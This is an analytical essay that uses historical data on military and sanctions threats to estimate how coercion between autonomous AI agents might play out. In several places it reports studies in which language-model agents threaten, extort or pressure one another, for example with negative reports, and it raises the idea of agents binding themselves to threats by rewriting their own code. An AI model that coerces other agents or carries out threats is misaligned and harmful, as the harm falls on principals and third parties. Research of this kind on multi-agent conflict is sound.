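# Empirical lessons from coercive diplomacy for conflict between autonomous AI agents

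## What a coercive threat is and when making one pays

Coercive diplomacy is the use of threats to change what another government does. Political scientists have studied it since the early Cold War, and some have built datasets of threats between states that record each demand, response and outcome. An AI agent is a software system, today usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Developers now use agents for scheduling, code review and research, sometimes alongside agents that serve someone else. When two agents' goals conflict, one can threaten the other, and the record of threats between states is an obvious source of evidence on what happens next.

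### Threats, brute force and compliance

In a coercive threat, one party, the threatener, makes a demand and says it will cause harm if the other party, the target, refuses. In 2003, President George W. Bush told Saddam Hussein and his sons to leave Iraq within 48 hours or face war, an example the political scientist Todd Sechser uses in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) describes a commercial example in which Bob has delegated some business decisions to an AI agent. Another agent threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising about Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob's agent decides how to respond, but the harm would fall on Bob, the principal.

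In *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished taking something by force from making someone hand it over. Brute force has to overcome the opponent's strength but needs no decision from them, while a threat works by influencing what the opponent wants to do. American threats failed to get Iraqi troops out of Kuwait in 1990 and early 1991, and American forces then expelled them in six weeks of fighting. An AI agent with write access to a shared calendar would be using brute force if it deleted a rival booking and entered its own.

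Threats may work on software agents even if the agents cannot feel pain. Schelling wrote that suffering requires a victim that "can feel pain or has something to lose", and remarked that a threat of pure damage will not work against an unmanned vehicle. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), who tested coercion between language-model agents in *Inter-Agent Influence*, in effect argue that such agents do have something to lose. An agent may not experience harm, but it depends on finishing its task, on its tools and on its performance scores, and another agent can damage any of these.

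Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, introduced the word "compellence" for threats meant to make the target change the existing situation. Deterrent threats are meant to keep the target from changing it. President Kennedy made a deterrent threat in October 1962 when he announced that the United States would retaliate fully against the Soviet Union if any nuclear missile was launched from Cuba against a country in the Western Hemisphere. President Truman made a compellent threat against an ally in June 1945, after French troops had occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans. He told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left the Aosta Valley. The advertising threat against Bob is compellent because Bob already trades in the market. It would be deterrent if Bob had not yet entered and the rival agent threatened to run the advertisements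 only if he did.

Compellence requires more of both parties than deterrence does. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, and the target decides whether ever to test it. A compellent threat needs a deadline, and Schelling noted that compliance is impossible if the deadline is too soon and unnecessary if it is too far off. A compellent demand can also be less clear, because "go back" doesn't specify how far, while "stop where you are" does. Often the threatener has to start doing harm and continue until the target complies, as Truman did with the supplies, so the threatener must be able both to sustain the harm and to stop it. Every threat also carries an assurance, usually unspoken, that a target who complies will escape the harm. An intruder who halts at a sentry's warning sees this assurance confirmed for as long as nobody shoots, but a party that withdraws a mile under pressure has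 no such proof that the threatener won't demand more.

Compliance means that the target does what the threatener demanded, in full or in part, because of the threat. The French complied when they left the Aosta Valley. In one setting that Smith and colleagues built, two AI assistants negotiated a meeting time for their users, and some coercive assistants threatened to file a negative report on their counterpart's collaboration. The counterpart complied if it accepted a worse time to avoid the report. It can be hard to show that a threat caused a concession, because other pressures may be present. In the same study's tests of AI reviewers, threats nearly always came with arguments, and the reviewers that gave way never cited the threats as their reason.

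Execution means that the threatener carries out the threat after the target refuses. The Soviet Union invaded Finland on 30 November 1939, after Finland rejected its territorial demands, and lost perhaps 127,000 soldiers in the war that followed. The scheduling assistant executes its threat if it files the report after its counterpart refuses.

A bluff is a threat the threatener does not intend to carry out. In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that Soviet rockets would "fly automatically" if the United States sent tanks to hold Berlin. This was probably a bluff, since Schelling suspected that Khrushchev had no missiles at the time that could reach Washington. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiation between language models, illustrates threatening language with an agent that demands a stone and says it will otherwise take all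 of it, so that both sides' claims become void. The agent is bluffing if it would settle for less after its partner refused. A threat that is not carried out was not necessarily a bluff, because governments have also made threats sincerely and changed their minds when the time came to act.

### The threat game

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, reduces this to a game with three steps. The threatener decides whether to make a threat, the target decides whether to give in, and if the target refuses, the threatener decides whether to carry the threat out. Clifton assigns payoffs to a version in which the threatener has already committed to carrying out the threat, so there is no payoff for a threat that is refused and then abandoned. The simplest assumption is that abandoning the threat puts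 both parties back at zero.

| What happens | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, target gives in | +5 | −5 |
| Threat, target refuses, threatener executes | −2 | −10 |
| Threat, target refuses, threatener backs down (assumed) | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters for the argument that follows. Giving in moves 5 units from one party to the other and destroys nothing, while carrying out the threat leaves the two parties 12 units worse off in total. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the field, uses "conflict" for any wasteful outcome like this, where the parties' interests partly overlap and another outcome would have been better for one of them and no worse for the other.

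Game theorists solve such a game backward from the last move. Suppose the target has refused. The threatener can execute the threat and get −2, or back down and get 0. Executing the threat cannot undo the refusal, so a rational threatener backs down. The target can predict this, so it expects 0 from refusing and −5 from giving in, and it refuses. The threatener can predict the refusal, so it expects to gain nothing from the threat. An equilibrium that passes this check at every step is called "subgame perfect", and no subgame-perfect equilibrium of the one-off threat game contains an executed threat.

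The conclusion requires that the parties meet only once, that no onlooker will treat them differently afterwards, that both are rational and know each other's payoffs, that the threatener is still free to choose at the last step, and that carrying out the threat would leave it worse off than not doing so. Threats between states often break the last premise, because war can deliver what the threatener demanded, as when Finland ended up ceding more territory than the Soviet Union had originally asked for. Negative advertising against Bob may achieve nothing except harm to Bob. A state that expects to gain from fighting needs no special device to make its threat believable, which is a reason for care in applying results about military threats to agents that would gain nothing by carrying out theirs.

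Clifton names several ways in which credibility, the target's belief that execution will follow, can return even when execution is wasteful.

A threatener that expects more encounters may accept a loss of 2 now to convince later targets that it will carry out its threats. With the payoffs above, carrying out a threat once is worthwhile if it raises the chance of collecting 5 on one later occasion by more than 40 percentage points. A smaller increase is enough if there are many later occasions. Targets can also accept losses now to influence later encounters. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives Finland and the Chechens as examples of small parties that may fight a losing war to become known as hard to subdue.

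People also punish others at their own expense when they have nothing left to gain. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects. Rejection leaves both with nothing, yet people typically reject splits they find unfair. Clifton treats the rejection as equivalent to carrying out a threat, and expects the same habit in systems with humans in the loop and perhaps in AI systems whose training has given them human-like rules of thumb. Sechser also uses the ultimatum game, but treats the proposer as the threatener and the responder as the target. Both readings are sound, and together they imply that a human-like sense of fairness would make targets readier to refuse and threateners readier to follow through, both of which must happen for a threat to be carried out.

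The remaining route is a commitment device, which removes a party's option to change its mind later or penalizes it for doing so. Schelling's example is an army that burns the bridge behind it so that the enemy knows it cannot retreat. In the threat game, any penalty for backing down that is larger than 2 makes execution the better choice after a refusal. Burning bridges suits deterrence, where the committed party only has to stay put. For compellence, Schelling described a driver who must get up so much speed that only the other car can prevent the crash. Clifton's agenda singles out the possibility that AI systems may be able to bind themselves by changing their own code. Targets can also bind themselves to refuse, and if both sides commit before learning of the other's commitment, their payoffs are −2 and −10.

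### The break-even calculation

If a threatener always executes after a refusal and the target complies with probability *q*, the threatener's expected payoff is 5*q* − 2(1 − *q*), or 7*q* − 2. The threatener breaks even at *q* = 2/7, about 29%, and does better by threatening than by staying silent if *q* is higher. In general, the break-even probability is the loss from execution divided by the sum of that loss and the value of the prize. If the loss were 5, as much as the prize is worth, the threatener would need compliance half the time. If it were 0.5, the threatener would need compliance only one time in eleven, so a threat could be worthwhile even if the target would probably refuse.

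A target that gives in loses 5 for certain. If it refuses, its expected loss is 10 multiplied by *e*, the chance that the threatener will execute the threat. Giving in is better only if *e* exceeds 50%, the ratio of the concession to the harm. A threatener can therefore get its way without being certain to act, and it needs a lower *e* if it asks for less. If the target would lose only 2 by giving in, any *e* above 20% would be enough.

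The game as described is incomplete. A threatener that never carries out its threats has an expected payoff of 5*q*, which cannot fall below zero, so everyone would bluff and targets would learn to ignore threats. Backing down must lead to some loss that the payoff table omits, for example because onlookers penalise it or later targets remember it. A success rate alone, such as the roughly 41% found in one count of compellent threats between states, cannot show that threats benefit those who make them. That also depends on what the threateners stood to gain, how often they followed through and what they lost by doing so.

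When threats are binding, the game has two stable outcomes, in which neither party would gain by changing its strategy alone. Either the threatener makes a threat and the target gives in, or the threatener makes no threat because the target would refuse. The parties cannot tell from the game alone which outcome to expect, so a threatener who expects the target to give in can end up threatening a target who expected no threat and will refuse. Surrogate goals, which draw threats towards something whose loss does not hurt the principal, are one proposal for reducing the harm when this happens.

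### Why rational parties still end in conflict

Mismatched expectations can lead a party to carry out a threat, but parties that can talk should be able to correct them. Fearon asked what stops the parties from doing so. War harms both sides, so there should always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting.

In Fearon's proof, two states dispute something they can divide, worth 1 in total. State A would win a war with probability *p*, and war would cost the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. Fighting is then worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B. Any division that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub> leaves both better off than war, and this range always exists because the costs are positive. Fearon illustrates this with two players dividing $100, each of whom can pay $20 to fight for an even chance at the whole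 sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. The result assumes that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake. Fearon found three coherent explanations of why rational states might still fail to agree on a division within the range.

The first obstacle is private information that the parties have reasons to misrepresent. If both players in the $100 example are sure of winning, each values fighting at $80 and no split satisfies both. They could share what they know, but each gains by looking stronger or more determined than it is, so neither can trust what the other says. Fearon shows that when statements carry no penalty in a simple take-it-or-leave-it bargain, the party making the demand makes the same one whatever the other announces. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would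 not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Berlin had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" and discounted the warning. Sometimes honesty would also weaken a party's position. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan knew its own army far better than Russia did, but explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely.

When a threatener does not know how much the target would give up, a larger demand would gain it more if accepted but is more likely to be refused. Unless fighting would do the threatener a lot of harm, its best demand is one that the target may well refuse. Some refusals are therefore a risk the threatener knowingly took.

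Parties may also agree on every fact and still fight because they cannot commit to keeping a bargain. A state that is growing stronger would like to promise its neighbour restraint, but it will have reason to ask for more once it is strong, and no court can hold it to the promise. The neighbour may therefore prefer to fight while it still can. Finland faced a version of this problem in 1939, when Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland and the Finns feared he would use them to press for further concessions. This is the difficulty with assurance in Schelling's second mile, and it can make refusing a small demand sensible even when the target fully believes the threat.

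The last explanation is that the stakes may be indivisible, as when two princes claim one throne. Fearon thought this the weakest of his explanations, because parties can usually compensate each other, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have reportedly done with construction contracts. Drawing on the political scientist Robert Powell's work, Clifton suggests that two parties that trust the same war simulator could let one simulated war decide who gets the prize, and avoid the losses of a real one. But the loser would still have to honour the result, which is a commitment problem. Clifton therefore treats commitment problems and private information as the explanations that matter most for AI systems.

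### Why past threats might, or might not, be a guide

Clifton's agenda concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It lists powerful agents extorting others and carrying out their threats among the potentially disastrous failures of cooperation. Since such agents did not exist in 2020, it proposed case studies of threats that people already make in nuclear deterrence, ransomware, hostage-taking and extortion rackets. Researchers would record what threateners gained and lost, what third parties suffered, and what made some targets more vulnerable than others.

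In the same passage, Clifton wrote that it was unclear how informative such cases would be about interactions between AI systems, and thought them most relevant where humans remain in the loop. Other parts of the agenda suggest reasons for this doubt. AI systems may be able to alter themselves, inspect one another's workings, and make commitments that no government can. They also lack some of the means humans use to make threats convincing, such as visible anger. Some may follow learned habits that don't fit a simple account of costs and benefits, in which case neither the threat game nor Fearon's bargaining range would predict their behavior well.

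In 2020 this doubt could only be abstract, because nobody had observed AI agents threatening each other under controlled conditions. When Smith and colleagues published their study devoted to coercion between AI agents in November 2026, they knew of no earlier one, although others had already observed language models making and carrying out threats in simulated wars. We can now compare such results with the record of states and ask which patterns in that record come from the structure common to all threats, and which come from governments being slow, secretive and answerable to a domestic audience.

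## How often threats between states succeed

The 41% success rate comes from the Militarized Compellent Threats dataset, which lists 210 threats that governments made against other governments between 1918 and 2001. In 87 cases, the target did what the threatener demanded. Researchers counting similar threats have found success rates from 14% to 55%. Much of the difference comes from what they counted as a threat, how they divided long conflicts into cases, and how much the target had to concede for a threat to count as a success. A base rate, the share of past cases in a defined class that ended in a given way, depends on all of these choices.

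### How Sechser built the dataset

Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, looked for cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another change the existing situation in some material way and threatened military force if it refused. The state making the threat, which he calls the challenger, could do so in words or through public military manoeuvres that coincided with the demand. He left out threats between states already at war with each other, and threats against rebels, terrorist groups and international organisations.

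Sechser counted a threat as compellent only if it demanded a material change. In 1950 the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai warned the United States not to cross the 38th parallel into North Korea. Some scholars call this threat compellent because Washington had already decided to cross, but Sechser excluded it because American forces had not yet done so. He also excluded demands that a state accept the loss of something the threatener had already seized. In 1996 Greece and Turkey each planted flags on the island of Imia in turn and warned the other to drop its claim, and either could have complied by doing nothing. Without such a rule, two parties who disagree about the rightful state of affairs will also disagree about whether a threat is compellent or deterrent.

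Each episode has one target and one threat of force. The Soviet threat against Britain and France during the 1956 Suez crisis therefore counts as two episodes. Japan's long list of demands on China in 1936 counts as one, because a single threat backed them all. Sechser kept threats that look insincere in hindsight, because the targets had to respond without hindsight. Some scholars believe the Bush administration would have invaded Iraq in 2003 whatever Saddam Hussein did. The failures in the dataset may include bluffs, and demands that the threatening state hoped the target would refuse.

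Sechser recorded compliance separately from "compulsion", which is how far the threatener achieved its aims when it used force. The expulsion of Iraqi troops from Kuwait therefore counts as compulsion but not compliance. A later change of behaviour doesn't count as compliance if the threat did not cause it. Iran's release of its American hostages in 1981, for example, doesn't count because the threat of force had faded by then.

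In the 87 successes, the target complied fully. Sechser also coded partial compliance, but he published no count of it in the article and treated it as failure in his comparisons. The other 123 episodes therefore include an unknown number in which the target met some of the demands. If partial compliance counts as success, the rate is at least 41% and may be much higher.

The average also reflects who was making threats and what they wanted. Japan made threats 28 times, the Soviet Union and Britain 26 times each, and the United States 21 times. The five years with the most threats were 1935 to 1939, when Germany and Japan were expanding. Only 23 of the 210 episodes involved a demand to remove or replace someone in the target's government. Territory was at issue in 123, so anyone who applies the 41% average to a new dispute is comparing it mainly with disputes over land.

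Data on past threats give some support to Schelling's view that compellence is harder than deterrence. Sechser cites two earlier studies of threats meant to protect a third state from attack, which found success rates of about 59% and, among great powers only, 50%. He considers the comparison with compellent threats tentative because governments make the two kinds of threat in different circumstances. Deterrent successes are also harder to verify, because a state that does not attack may never have meant to.

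### Why lists of disputes and crises mislead

Before this dataset existed, researchers mostly tested ideas about threats on two larger collections, one of militarized disputes and one of international crises. Neither separates compellent from deterrent threats, and many entries in both contain no threat of either kind. Even with generous matching rules, Sechser could match only 124 of 1,881 militarized disputes between 1918 and 2001 (6.6%) and 117 of 435 crises (27%) to a compellent threat in his own list. The disputes include airspace violations and exchanges of fire between border guards. The crises include American aid to Greece and Turkey in 1947 and North Korea's surprise invasion of the South in 1950, neither of which involved a coercive demand.

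These collections may also miss some of the most effective threats. They cover events in which someone took military action or war became more likely, so they may not include a threat if the target gave in at once.

Researchers using the crisis data also often asked which side won, which credits threats with results that armies achieved, as in Kuwait. In *Compelling with the Bomb?*, a 2024 paper on nuclear threats, Downes and Glaser stress that winning a crisis is different from successful compellence, and that a crisis may contain compellent threats, deterrent threats, both or neither. They re-examined a well-known study that had found that states with a nuclear monopoly tend to prevail in crises, and found that only 6% of its cases contained a nuclear compellent threat.

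Wars can also distort the count in the other direction. An earlier dataset of compellent threats, published by the political scientist Walter Petersen in 1986, counted every war between states as a failed threat. It therefore lists Egypt and Syria as having made failed threats in 1973, although they attacked Israel without first making any demand.

### How the rate changes with the definition

Many studies of American and Western policy examine a different category, coercive diplomacy, and their definitions change which cases qualify. George and Simons, in *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, restrict the term to defensive threats, which aim to stop or reverse something an opponent has already begun. They call offensive demands blackmail. Their definition would exclude the German and Japanese demands of the late 1930s, which make up a large part of Sechser's busiest period. It also allows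 small military actions that demonstrate resolve. The U.S. Institute of Peace's *The United States and Coercive Diplomacy*, edited by Robert Art and Patrick Cronin, covers both threats and the limited use of force in American attempts since the Cold War. Under such definitions, a case can count as a diplomatic success even if the target gave in after air strikes.

Jakobsen (2007), in *Coercive Diplomacy*, lists 37 Western attempts between 1990 and 2005 to stop military aggression, weapons programmes or terrorism. He calls a success "cheap" if the target complied without any use of force and "costly" if it complied after limited force. Escalation to full-scale force counts as failure. Force counts as limited if the target could still have fought on when it gave in, regardless of how many bombs were dropped, so NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo is a costly success. Jakobsen also separates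 lasting compliance from compliance that the target later reversed.

Only 2 of the 37 attempts (5%), against Haiti in 1994 and Libya in 2003, produced lasting compliance without any use of force. Adding Bosnia, Iraqi Kurdistan and Kosovo, where compliance lasted but force was used, brings the total to 5, or 14%. Another ten attempts produced temporary compliance, as when Iraq agreed to stop obstructing United Nations weapons inspectors and then obstructed them again. Including those raises the total to 15, or 41%. Two of the remaining attempts, against Iran and North Korea, were still under way when Jakobsen wrote. The 41% rate matches Sechser's only by coincidence, because Sechser counted full compliance whether or not it lasted.

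The rate also depends on whether researchers count attempts or conflicts. Haiti's military rulers withstood two rounds of sanctions before a credible threat of invasion, together with inducements, persuaded them to step down. This counts as one success in three attempts or one success in one conflict. Of the 21 attempts to stop military aggression that Jakobsen studied, 4 brought lasting success (19%). Those attempts took place in eight conflicts, so Western governments eventually got lasting compliance in half of the conflicts. For a threatener that loses little by trying again, the rate per conflict is more relevant.

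Nuclear threats are so rare that a single judgement can move the rate substantially. Downes and Glaser count a case if a nuclear-armed state demanded a change to the existing situation and threatened, openly or tacitly, to use a nuclear weapon. They find ten such threats since 1945 and consider three of them plausible successes, which gives 30%:

- the American threat of further atomic bombings after Hiroshima in 1945
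- the American threat during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962
- the second of two Soviet threats in 1969 meant to bring China back to border negotiations

Sechser's rules would change this 30% rate. He excludes wartime threats, which would remove the Japan case, and he counts each target separately. Downes and Glaser's ten threats had sixteen targets, so the second rule alone would lower the rate to 19%.

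The two studies also disagree about Suez. Sechser records the Soviet threat against France as a success, while Downes and Glaser record it as a failure because they think France and Britain very likely withdrew for other reasons. Downes and Glaser also caution that their study examines the conditions under which nuclear threats succeed and was not designed to estimate how often they do.

A similar dispute surrounds American threats. In *Cheap Threats* (2016), the political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain reported that 55% of American compellent threats succeeded during the Cold War but only 25% afterwards. She argued that war had come to require so little sacrifice from the United States that its threats no longer showed determination. Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, objected that the comparison rests on 19 cases, 11 from the Cold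 War and 8 from later years. If the true rate had been the same in both periods, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in five.

Sechser also questioned three of the six Cold War successes. Chamberlain credited a secret nuclear threat with bringing China to accept an armistice in Korea in 1953, but there is no evidence that the threat reached Chinese officials. In 1970 the United States sent ships to the Mediterranean while Syrian tanks were invading Jordan. Sechser argues that the aim was to deter the Soviet Union, and that mechanical breakdowns and Jordanian resistance stopped the tanks. In 1972 the United States had to carry out its threat to bomb Hanoi and Haiphong before North Vietnam would sign a ceasefire agreement. That agreement was almost identical to one North Vietnam had accepted three months earlier.

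If these three cases are failures, the Cold War rate falls to 3 of 11, or 27%, and the difference between the periods almost disappears. Sechser considers the cases too ambiguous to support a claim that American threats once worked better, but does not insist that they are clear failures. Chamberlain's results are therefore weak evidence that threats fail when they require little sacrifice from whoever makes them. That idea would matter a good deal for software agents, which may sacrifice almost nothing when they make threats.

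### Threats of economic sanctions

A state that imposes economic sanctions usually can't seize what it demanded, as it might in a war. Cutting off trade harms the target, and often the threatener too, but the target must still decide to change its policy. Sanctions are therefore a closer parallel than war to the advertising threat against Bob.

*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi 2014) describes 1,412 cases in which one or more states threatened or imposed sanctions to change another state's policy. Governments imposed sanctions in 845 cases and only threatened them in the other 567. The standard for a threat is looser than Sechser's. The threatening state only has to identify the offending behaviour and say that sanctions are possible, and a statement by a single legislator can be enough. About half the cases are purely trade disputes, and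 the United States was the main threatener in 48%. Each target counts as a separate case, so one policy can produce many cases, such as the 71 that came from American pressure on members of the International Criminal Court to exempt Americans from prosecution.

The coders recorded whether each case ended in a partial or complete concession by the target, a negotiated settlement, a stalemate or the threatener giving up, and whether that happened before or after sanctions began. Morgan and colleagues then calculated the success rate in several ways. Counting only partial or complete concessions gives 384 successes, or 27% of all cases. Adding negotiated settlements raises the number to 576, or 41%. The coders also scored how well each side did from 0 to 10, and the threatener scored higher than the target in 32% of cases.

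All three percentages count 388 cases that were still running or had no known outcome as failures. Without those cases, the rates rise to 37.5%, 56% and 44%. The reported success rate of sanctions can therefore range from 27% to 56% for the same events.

These figures combine threats with sanctions already in force, so none of them is a success rate for threats alone. Of the 576 successes under the broader definition, 262 came before any sanctions were imposed and 314 came afterwards, which is 37% of the 845 cases with imposed sanctions. The 262 earlier successes are 46% of the 567 cases that never went beyond a threat, but that percentage leaves out every threat that failed and led to sanctions.

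Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013) avoided this mistake in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* by counting a threat as failed if sanctions followed. In the earlier version of the data they used, which covers 1971 to 2000, 332 of 510 imposed sanctions (65%) came after a threat. If the same share holds for 1945 to 2005, governments made about 1,117 threats in that period, and the 262 early successes give a success rate of roughly 23%. If every imposed sanction had followed a threat, the rate would be 19%. These estimates again treat unknown outcomes as failures, so the true rate may be higher. The 37% success rate for imposed sanctions doesn't show that inflicting harm works better than threatening it, because the targets most willing to give in may already have done so.

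In the illustrative threat game, a threatener that always follows through needs compliance about 29% of the time to break even. With those payoffs, military threats, which succeed 41% of the time, would be worth making on average, but sanctions threats, which succeed 23% of the time, would not. The sanctions figure is probably the better starting point for a dispute between AI agents where carrying out the threat gains the threatener nothing, although many of the threats it covers were vaguer than an agent's specific ultimatum would be.

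Narrower classes would give better estimates, and the sanctions data can help define them. Bapat and colleagues took 18 factors that earlier studies had linked to success and ran a regression for each of the 262,143 possible combinations. Heavy economic costs for the target and the involvement of an international institution were associated with success both when sanctions were threatened and when they were imposed, almost regardless of which other factors were included. Other factors mattered at only one stage or had opposite associations with success at the two stages. Financial sanctions, for example, tended to do worse as threats and better once imposed.

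These collections are of little use for judging recent practice, because Sechser's list ends in 2001 and the published sanctions data end in 2005. Morgan and Bapat's website offers version 4.0 of the sanctions data with a file of corrections, so a new count could differ slightly from the published one. Some of the widest gaps in the table below come from applying different definitions to the same cases.

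| Source | Class of threat | Cases | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sechser | Compellent threats of force between states, 1918–2001 | 210 | Full compliance | 41% |
| Jakobsen | Western coercive diplomacy, 1990–2005 | 37 | Lasting compliance without force | 5% |
| Jakobsen | Same | 37 | Lasting compliance, limited force allowed | 14% |
| Jakobsen | Same | 37 | Lasting or temporary compliance, limited force allowed | 41% |
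| Downes and Glaser | Nuclear compellent threats since 1945 | 10 | Compliance plausibly due to the threat | 30% |
| Chamberlain, as reported by Sechser | American compellent threats, Cold War | 11 | Target concedes before execution | 55% (27% after Sechser's recoding) |
| Chamberlain, as reported by Sechser | American compellent threats, after the Cold War | 8 | Target concedes before execution | 25% |
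| Morgan and colleagues | Sanctions threatened or imposed, 1945–2005 | 1,412 | Partial or complete concession | 27% |
| Morgan and colleagues | Same | 1,412 | Concession or negotiated settlement | 41% |
| Morgan and colleagues | Same, known outcomes only | 1,024 | Concession or negotiated settlement | 56% |
| Estimate from Morgan and colleagues and Bapat and colleagues | Threats of sanctions, 1945–2005 | About 1,117 | Concession or settlement before sanctions begin | About 23% |
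| Calculated from Morgan and colleagues | Imposed sanctions, 1945–2005 | 845 | Concession or settlement after sanctions begin | 37% |

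## How often threats are carried out, and what the record leaves out

A success rate is the share of targets that gave in, and it doesn't include what happened to the others. The damage that threats cause depends mostly on how many threateners follow through after a refusal.

### Four ways a threat can end

Bob's rival has threatened to pay for negative advertising unless Bob leaves the local market. If Bob leaves and the rival doesn't run the advertisements, that is compliance. If Bob stays, the rival either runs them, which is execution after refusal, or backs down. The rival may also run them after Bob has left, which is execution despite compliance. The table below uses the payoffs of the illustrative threat game. The last row is based on the assumption that the payoffs for giving in and for execution can be added together.

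| Outcome | Threatener | Target | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | +5 | −5 | 0 |
| Execution after refusal | −2 | −10 | −12 |
| Backing down after refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Execution despite compliance | +3 | −15 | −12 |

Carrying out the threat destroys 12 units whether or not Bob complied. Threats should be carried out much more often after refusal, and so cause more of the total harm, because a threatener that already has what it wanted usually gains nothing by spending 2 more units to punish the target.

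The expected destruction from a threat is therefore roughly 12 × (1 − *q*) × *e*, where *q* is the chance that the target complies and *e* is the chance that the threatener carries out the threat after a refusal. If 40% of targets comply, the expected destruction is 1.4 units per threat when threateners follow through after one refusal in five, and 5.8 units when they follow through after four in five.

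Carrying out a threat after the target has complied can do damage even if it is rare, because a target that fears it has less reason to comply. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that coercion needs both a credible threat and a credible promise not to carry it out if the target complies. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 20% chance that the advertisements will run even if he leaves. His expected loss from leaving rises from 5 to 7, so he should leave only if he thinks the chance that they will run if he refuses is above 70%, instead of 50%. If the Bush administration was set on invading Iraq in 2003 whatever Saddam Hussein did, he had nothing to gain by complying.

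### How often execution follows refusal

There is no clean figure for how often states carry out their military threats. Sechser recorded whether the threatener used violent force at any point during an episode and whether the target suffered at least 100 deaths as a result. He did not report how often either occurred, or how often force achieved the threatener's aims, in the article that introduced the data.

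The dataset is public, so anyone can count the refused threats that led to force, but the count would be approximate. Force "at any point" could include a small strike made before the target had answered. A border raid also counts as force, even if the threat was of a full invasion. The 100-death threshold helps separate minor from major action, and Sechser chose it because casualty figures were too imprecise for a lower one. The number of refusals is also uncertain because some of the 123 failures were partial concessions.

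Sechser's published figures do allow a loose upper estimate. In 81 of those 123 episodes, the threatener mobilised troops or held conspicuous manoeuvres. If no state attacked without such a display, threats were carried out in at most 66% of the episodes. Some attacks may have come without one, so this limit is uncertain. The true rate could also be far lower, because a state can mobilise its troops and then send them home.

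Carrying out a military threat does not always win what the state demanded. In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) list among their examples of failed threats Britain's attempt to coerce Egypt over the Suez Canal in 1956, China's demand in 1979 that Vietnam end its invasion of Cambodia, and the demand that Iraq leave Kuwait. All three threats ended in an attack. The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, but Britain withdrew without control of the canal, and Vietnamese troops stayed in Cambodia for another decade. Even so, the hope of winning by force gives states an extra reason to follow through. A military execution rate, if one existed, would therefore probably overstate how often threats are carried out by agents that can punish a refusal but cannot take what they demanded.

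Sanctions offer a closer parallel, and Morgan and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of how often threats are carried out. Of the roughly 1,117 sanctions threats estimated earlier, 262 brought a concession or settlement before any sanctions began. The target refused in the other 855 or so cases, and about 550 of those threats (64%) were carried out. Overall, about 23% of threats brought a concession or settlement, 49% led to sanctions and 27% ended with neither.

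The estimate does not depend heavily on the assumption that 65% of imposed sanctions followed a threat. The execution rate would be 73% if all of them had, and 58% if only half had. Some of the cases counted as ending with neither a concession nor sanctions have unknown outcomes, so threateners may have backed down less often than these figures imply. Governments probably carried out explicit ultimatums more often than vague warnings, which also count as threats in these data, but the sanctions they imposed may have been milder than those they had threatened.

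This changes the earlier break-even calculation, which assumed that the threatener always follows through. With the same illustrative payoffs, a threatener that follows through after 64% of refusals, and loses nothing when it backs down, breaks even if targets comply 20% of the time instead of 29%. Threats of sanctions succeed about 23% of the time, so they would then be slightly profitable. But if the threatener lost even 1 unit each time it backed down, these threats would be unprofitable again.

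Under the same payoffs, a target facing a 64% chance that the threat will be carried out should give in, yet most targets of sanctions threats refused. For many of them, conceding may have been worse, relative to the sanctions, than in the illustrative example. Others may have had good reason to doubt the particular threat they faced. If targets give in to the threats they find most believable, the threateners most likely to act never have to, and the 64% figure would be lower than the rate at which threateners would have acted if every target had refused.

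### How threats enter the record

Recorded threats are not a random sample of possible threats, and the distortion this causes is called a selection effect. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, traces the problem to the choices that create a case. If the same factors influence both whether a threat is made and how it ends, comparing recorded threats can mislead us about what makes threats work.

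Governments rarely make explicit threats, even against their rivals. Atkinson, Jackson and Williford (2021), in *Rivalry, Uncertainty, and Militarized Compellent Threats*, combined Sechser's data with a list of rivalries, meaning pairs of states that had been in at least three militarised disputes over similar issues. They treated each rival's behaviour towards the other in each year from 1918 to 2001 as a separate observation. A compellent threat occurred in 134 of 9,290 observations, or 1.4%.

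Rivals made more threats when circumstances favoured them. The estimated chance of a threat in a given year was 1.2% if the target had no other rivals and 2.1% if it had eleven. A state with eleven other rivals was less likely to make a threat than a state with none (1.0% against 1.7%). States also made more threats after gaining military strength relative to their rival, and the odds of a threat were about 80% lower if the target had nuclear weapons. States with new leaders made more threats, but states were not more likely to threaten rivals that had new leaders. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a new leader always has a reason to look determined, while a state that threatens a rival's new leader may find that leader tougher than the last.

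Recorded success rates therefore describe threats against targets that often looked vulnerable at the time, and a threat against a randomly chosen rival would probably succeed less often. The list of rivalries also leaves out pairs of states in which one always gives way before a dispute becomes militarised.

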